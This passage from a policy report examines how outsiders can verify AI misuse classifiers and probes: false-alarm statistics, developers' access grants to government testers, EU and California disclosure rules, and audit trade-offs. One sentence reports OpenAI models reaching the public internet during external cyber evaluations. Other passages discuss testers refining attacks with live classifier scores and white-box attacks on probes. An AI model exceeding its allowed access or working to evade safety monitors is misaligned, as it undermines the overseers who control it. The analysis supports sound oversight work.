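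They also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. With the recorded answers, an outsider could work out how much harmful text came before each flag.

An outsider with an ordinary account can measure some things, such as the false alarm rate, but only roughly. Someone who sent 10,000 harmless requests to a system with a 0.05% false alarm rate would expect about five blocks. If exactly five requests were blocked, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.016% to 0.12%, which is too wide to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

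### What government testers have received

Developers can show a detector to a few testers in confidence instead of publishing it or hiding it from everyone. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described what they had given government testers.

| Resource | Anthropic, to CAISI and UK AISI | OpenAI, to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards still in development | Yes | Yes |
| Models with safeguards removed | Yes | Yes, with some removed |
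| Details of the safeguards' design | Yes | Yes |
| Output of the detectors | Live classifier scores | The monitoring models' written reasoning |
| List of known weaknesses | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Protection from account bans | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Detectors' weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Anthropic found that live scores let testers refine their attacks and that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Neither company compared testers who had this access with equally skilled testers who didn't, so it is unclear how much the access itself contributed.

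Neither account mentions giving an outsider the weights of both the detector and the host model, which would be the most demanding test. Anthropic's account also predates its paper on probes. If anyone has attacked a production probe with white-box access, the results don't seem to be public.

Giving testers confidential access also has risks. Each tester could leak what they know, and testing with reduced safeguards can go wrong. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during external cyber evaluations, including one run by UK AISI.

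The public also has to trust that testers can report bad news. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish. An assessor who finds that a detector is weak may therefore need the developer's permission to publish the finding. OpenAI also offers to pay assessors, but the payment never depends on the result.

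### What the rules require

The European code gives regulators much more information than the public. A developer that signs it must send the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, a report describing every safety measure and its limitations. The developer can remove material from this report only if national security law requires it. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of each measure. The public gets a summary, and the developer can leave out anything whose disclosure would make the safeguards less effective, presumably including a probe's weights, layer and threshold.

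The code also requires independent outside evaluators for most new frontier models. Where appropriate, these evaluators get access to the model's activations and gradients, which an outsider attacking a closed model's probe lacks. The code doesn't specify whether they also get a detector's weights. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but UK AISI took months to develop its automated search.

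A separate commitment covers evaluators who study a model after its release. The developer can't retaliate against those who follow certain rules, and it normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days. It can hold them back longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A working method for getting past a misuse probe could easily be such a case.

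The code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to demand information and access to models was due to start on August 2, 2026.

California requires less disclosure about safeguards. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to publish reports about them. But the law firm ZwillGen notes that developers can redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a developer could probably justify hiding a probe's details on any of the first three grounds. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier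 Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so the public might never learn that a detector had failed.

### What each arrangement lets outsiders verify

The table compares publishing a probe's design and weights, giving them to an auditor in confidence, and keeping everything secret.

| What outsiders might want to know | Full publication | Confidential audit | Full secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system blocks harmless requests | Roughly, by sending requests | Yes, from samples of real traffic | Roughly, by sending requests |
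| Whether ordinary customers can get past it | Yes, by attacking the service | Yes | Yes, by attacking the service and risking a ban |
| Whether the probe withstands attackers who have its weights | Only if the host model is open | Yes, if the auditor gets the weights and the host model's activations | No |
| Whether the developer's test results are correct | Only if the host model and test data are also public | Yes, if the auditor gets the test data | No |
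| Whether the tested probe is the one in use | No | Yes, if the auditor can inspect the live system | No |

Publishing a closed model's probe would do little to help researchers or most attackers, because they would still lack the activations. If the model is open, publishing the probe would let anyone check it thoroughly, but also let anyone prepare attacks on it in private.

For a closed model, a confidential audit is therefore the only one of these arrangements that lets an outsider test the probe against a fully informed attacker. The auditor could then publish one number, such as recall at a stated false positive rate when the attacker has the weights. The public would learn a lot about the probe from that number, while attackers would learn almost nothing they could use.

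Audits conflict with frequent replacement. A developer that trains a new probe every week would replace it more than once during a 20-day evaluation, so the auditor's result would apply to a probe no longer in use. The auditor could instead test several probes from the same training process and report the worst result. This would work only if the developer kept the process stable, but a developer responding to a leak or a new attack would want to change it.
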